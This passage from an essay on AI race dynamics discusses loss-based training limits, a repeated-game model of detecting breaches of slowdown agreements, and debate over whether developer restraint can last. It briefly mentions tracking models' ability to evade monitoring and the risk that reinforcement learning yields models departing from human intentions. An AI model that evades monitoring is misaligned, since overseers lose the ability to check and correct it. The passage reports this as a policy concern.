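A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan adds that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would therefore also track overall capability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

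Bad measurement can undo cooperation even among patient developers. Suppose a rival detects a breach with probability d. In the game above, a developer that breaches gains 1 now, but this reduces its payoff from the next round by an average of 2dδ, so cooperation requires δ to be at least 1/(2d). With perfect detection, that minimum is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 if rivals detect three quarters of breaches, and to 1 if they detect only half, in which case any developer that discounts the future at all will cheat. A developer that could keep its models' loss above the limit while improving them by other means would be nearly undetectable, at least by that measure.

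Competitors that deliberately agree to slow down may also face legal obstacles, although satisficing firms can collude without communicating, as earlier sections showed. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. OpenAI's statement describes competition as a protection against concentrated power.

### Whether restraint can last

People who expect competition to punish restraint can cite the companies' own statements. Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for favorable regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a more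 basic problem, which is that Anthropic gives others a reason to race too by staying at the front to set a good example. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company that is behind can still set a good example to some extent.

A comment under StanislavKrym's post shows how a well-meaning developer can end up racing. Suppose powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. If Anthropic alone stopped, that chance would fall by 20 percentage points. The commenter concludes that it is rational for Anthropic to ask for a slowdown by all developers and to keep going if that doesn't happen. But any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same calculation, so they would all race, even if a joint slowdown could raise the chance to 90 percent.

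The other view is that restraint can last if rivals can see it, if it depends on what they do, and if they match it. The repeated-game results would suggest this, and some of these conditions were in place by December 2026: companies had begun to share data, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and its delay was short enough to make up. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay also came within a few months of each other, so neither company fell far behind by holding back. We don't know whether either would have returned to full speed if the other had never slowed down, so we can't tell whether their restraint was conditional or they made two separate decisions.

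Restraint that lasts may still be too weak to make much difference. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers per hour, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. Lifland believes making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. Under his plan, if China refused, US developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. This strategy is also conditional, but it starts with a much larger concession than a six-week one, and it needs the cooperation of the competitors who have so far shown the least interest in slowing down.
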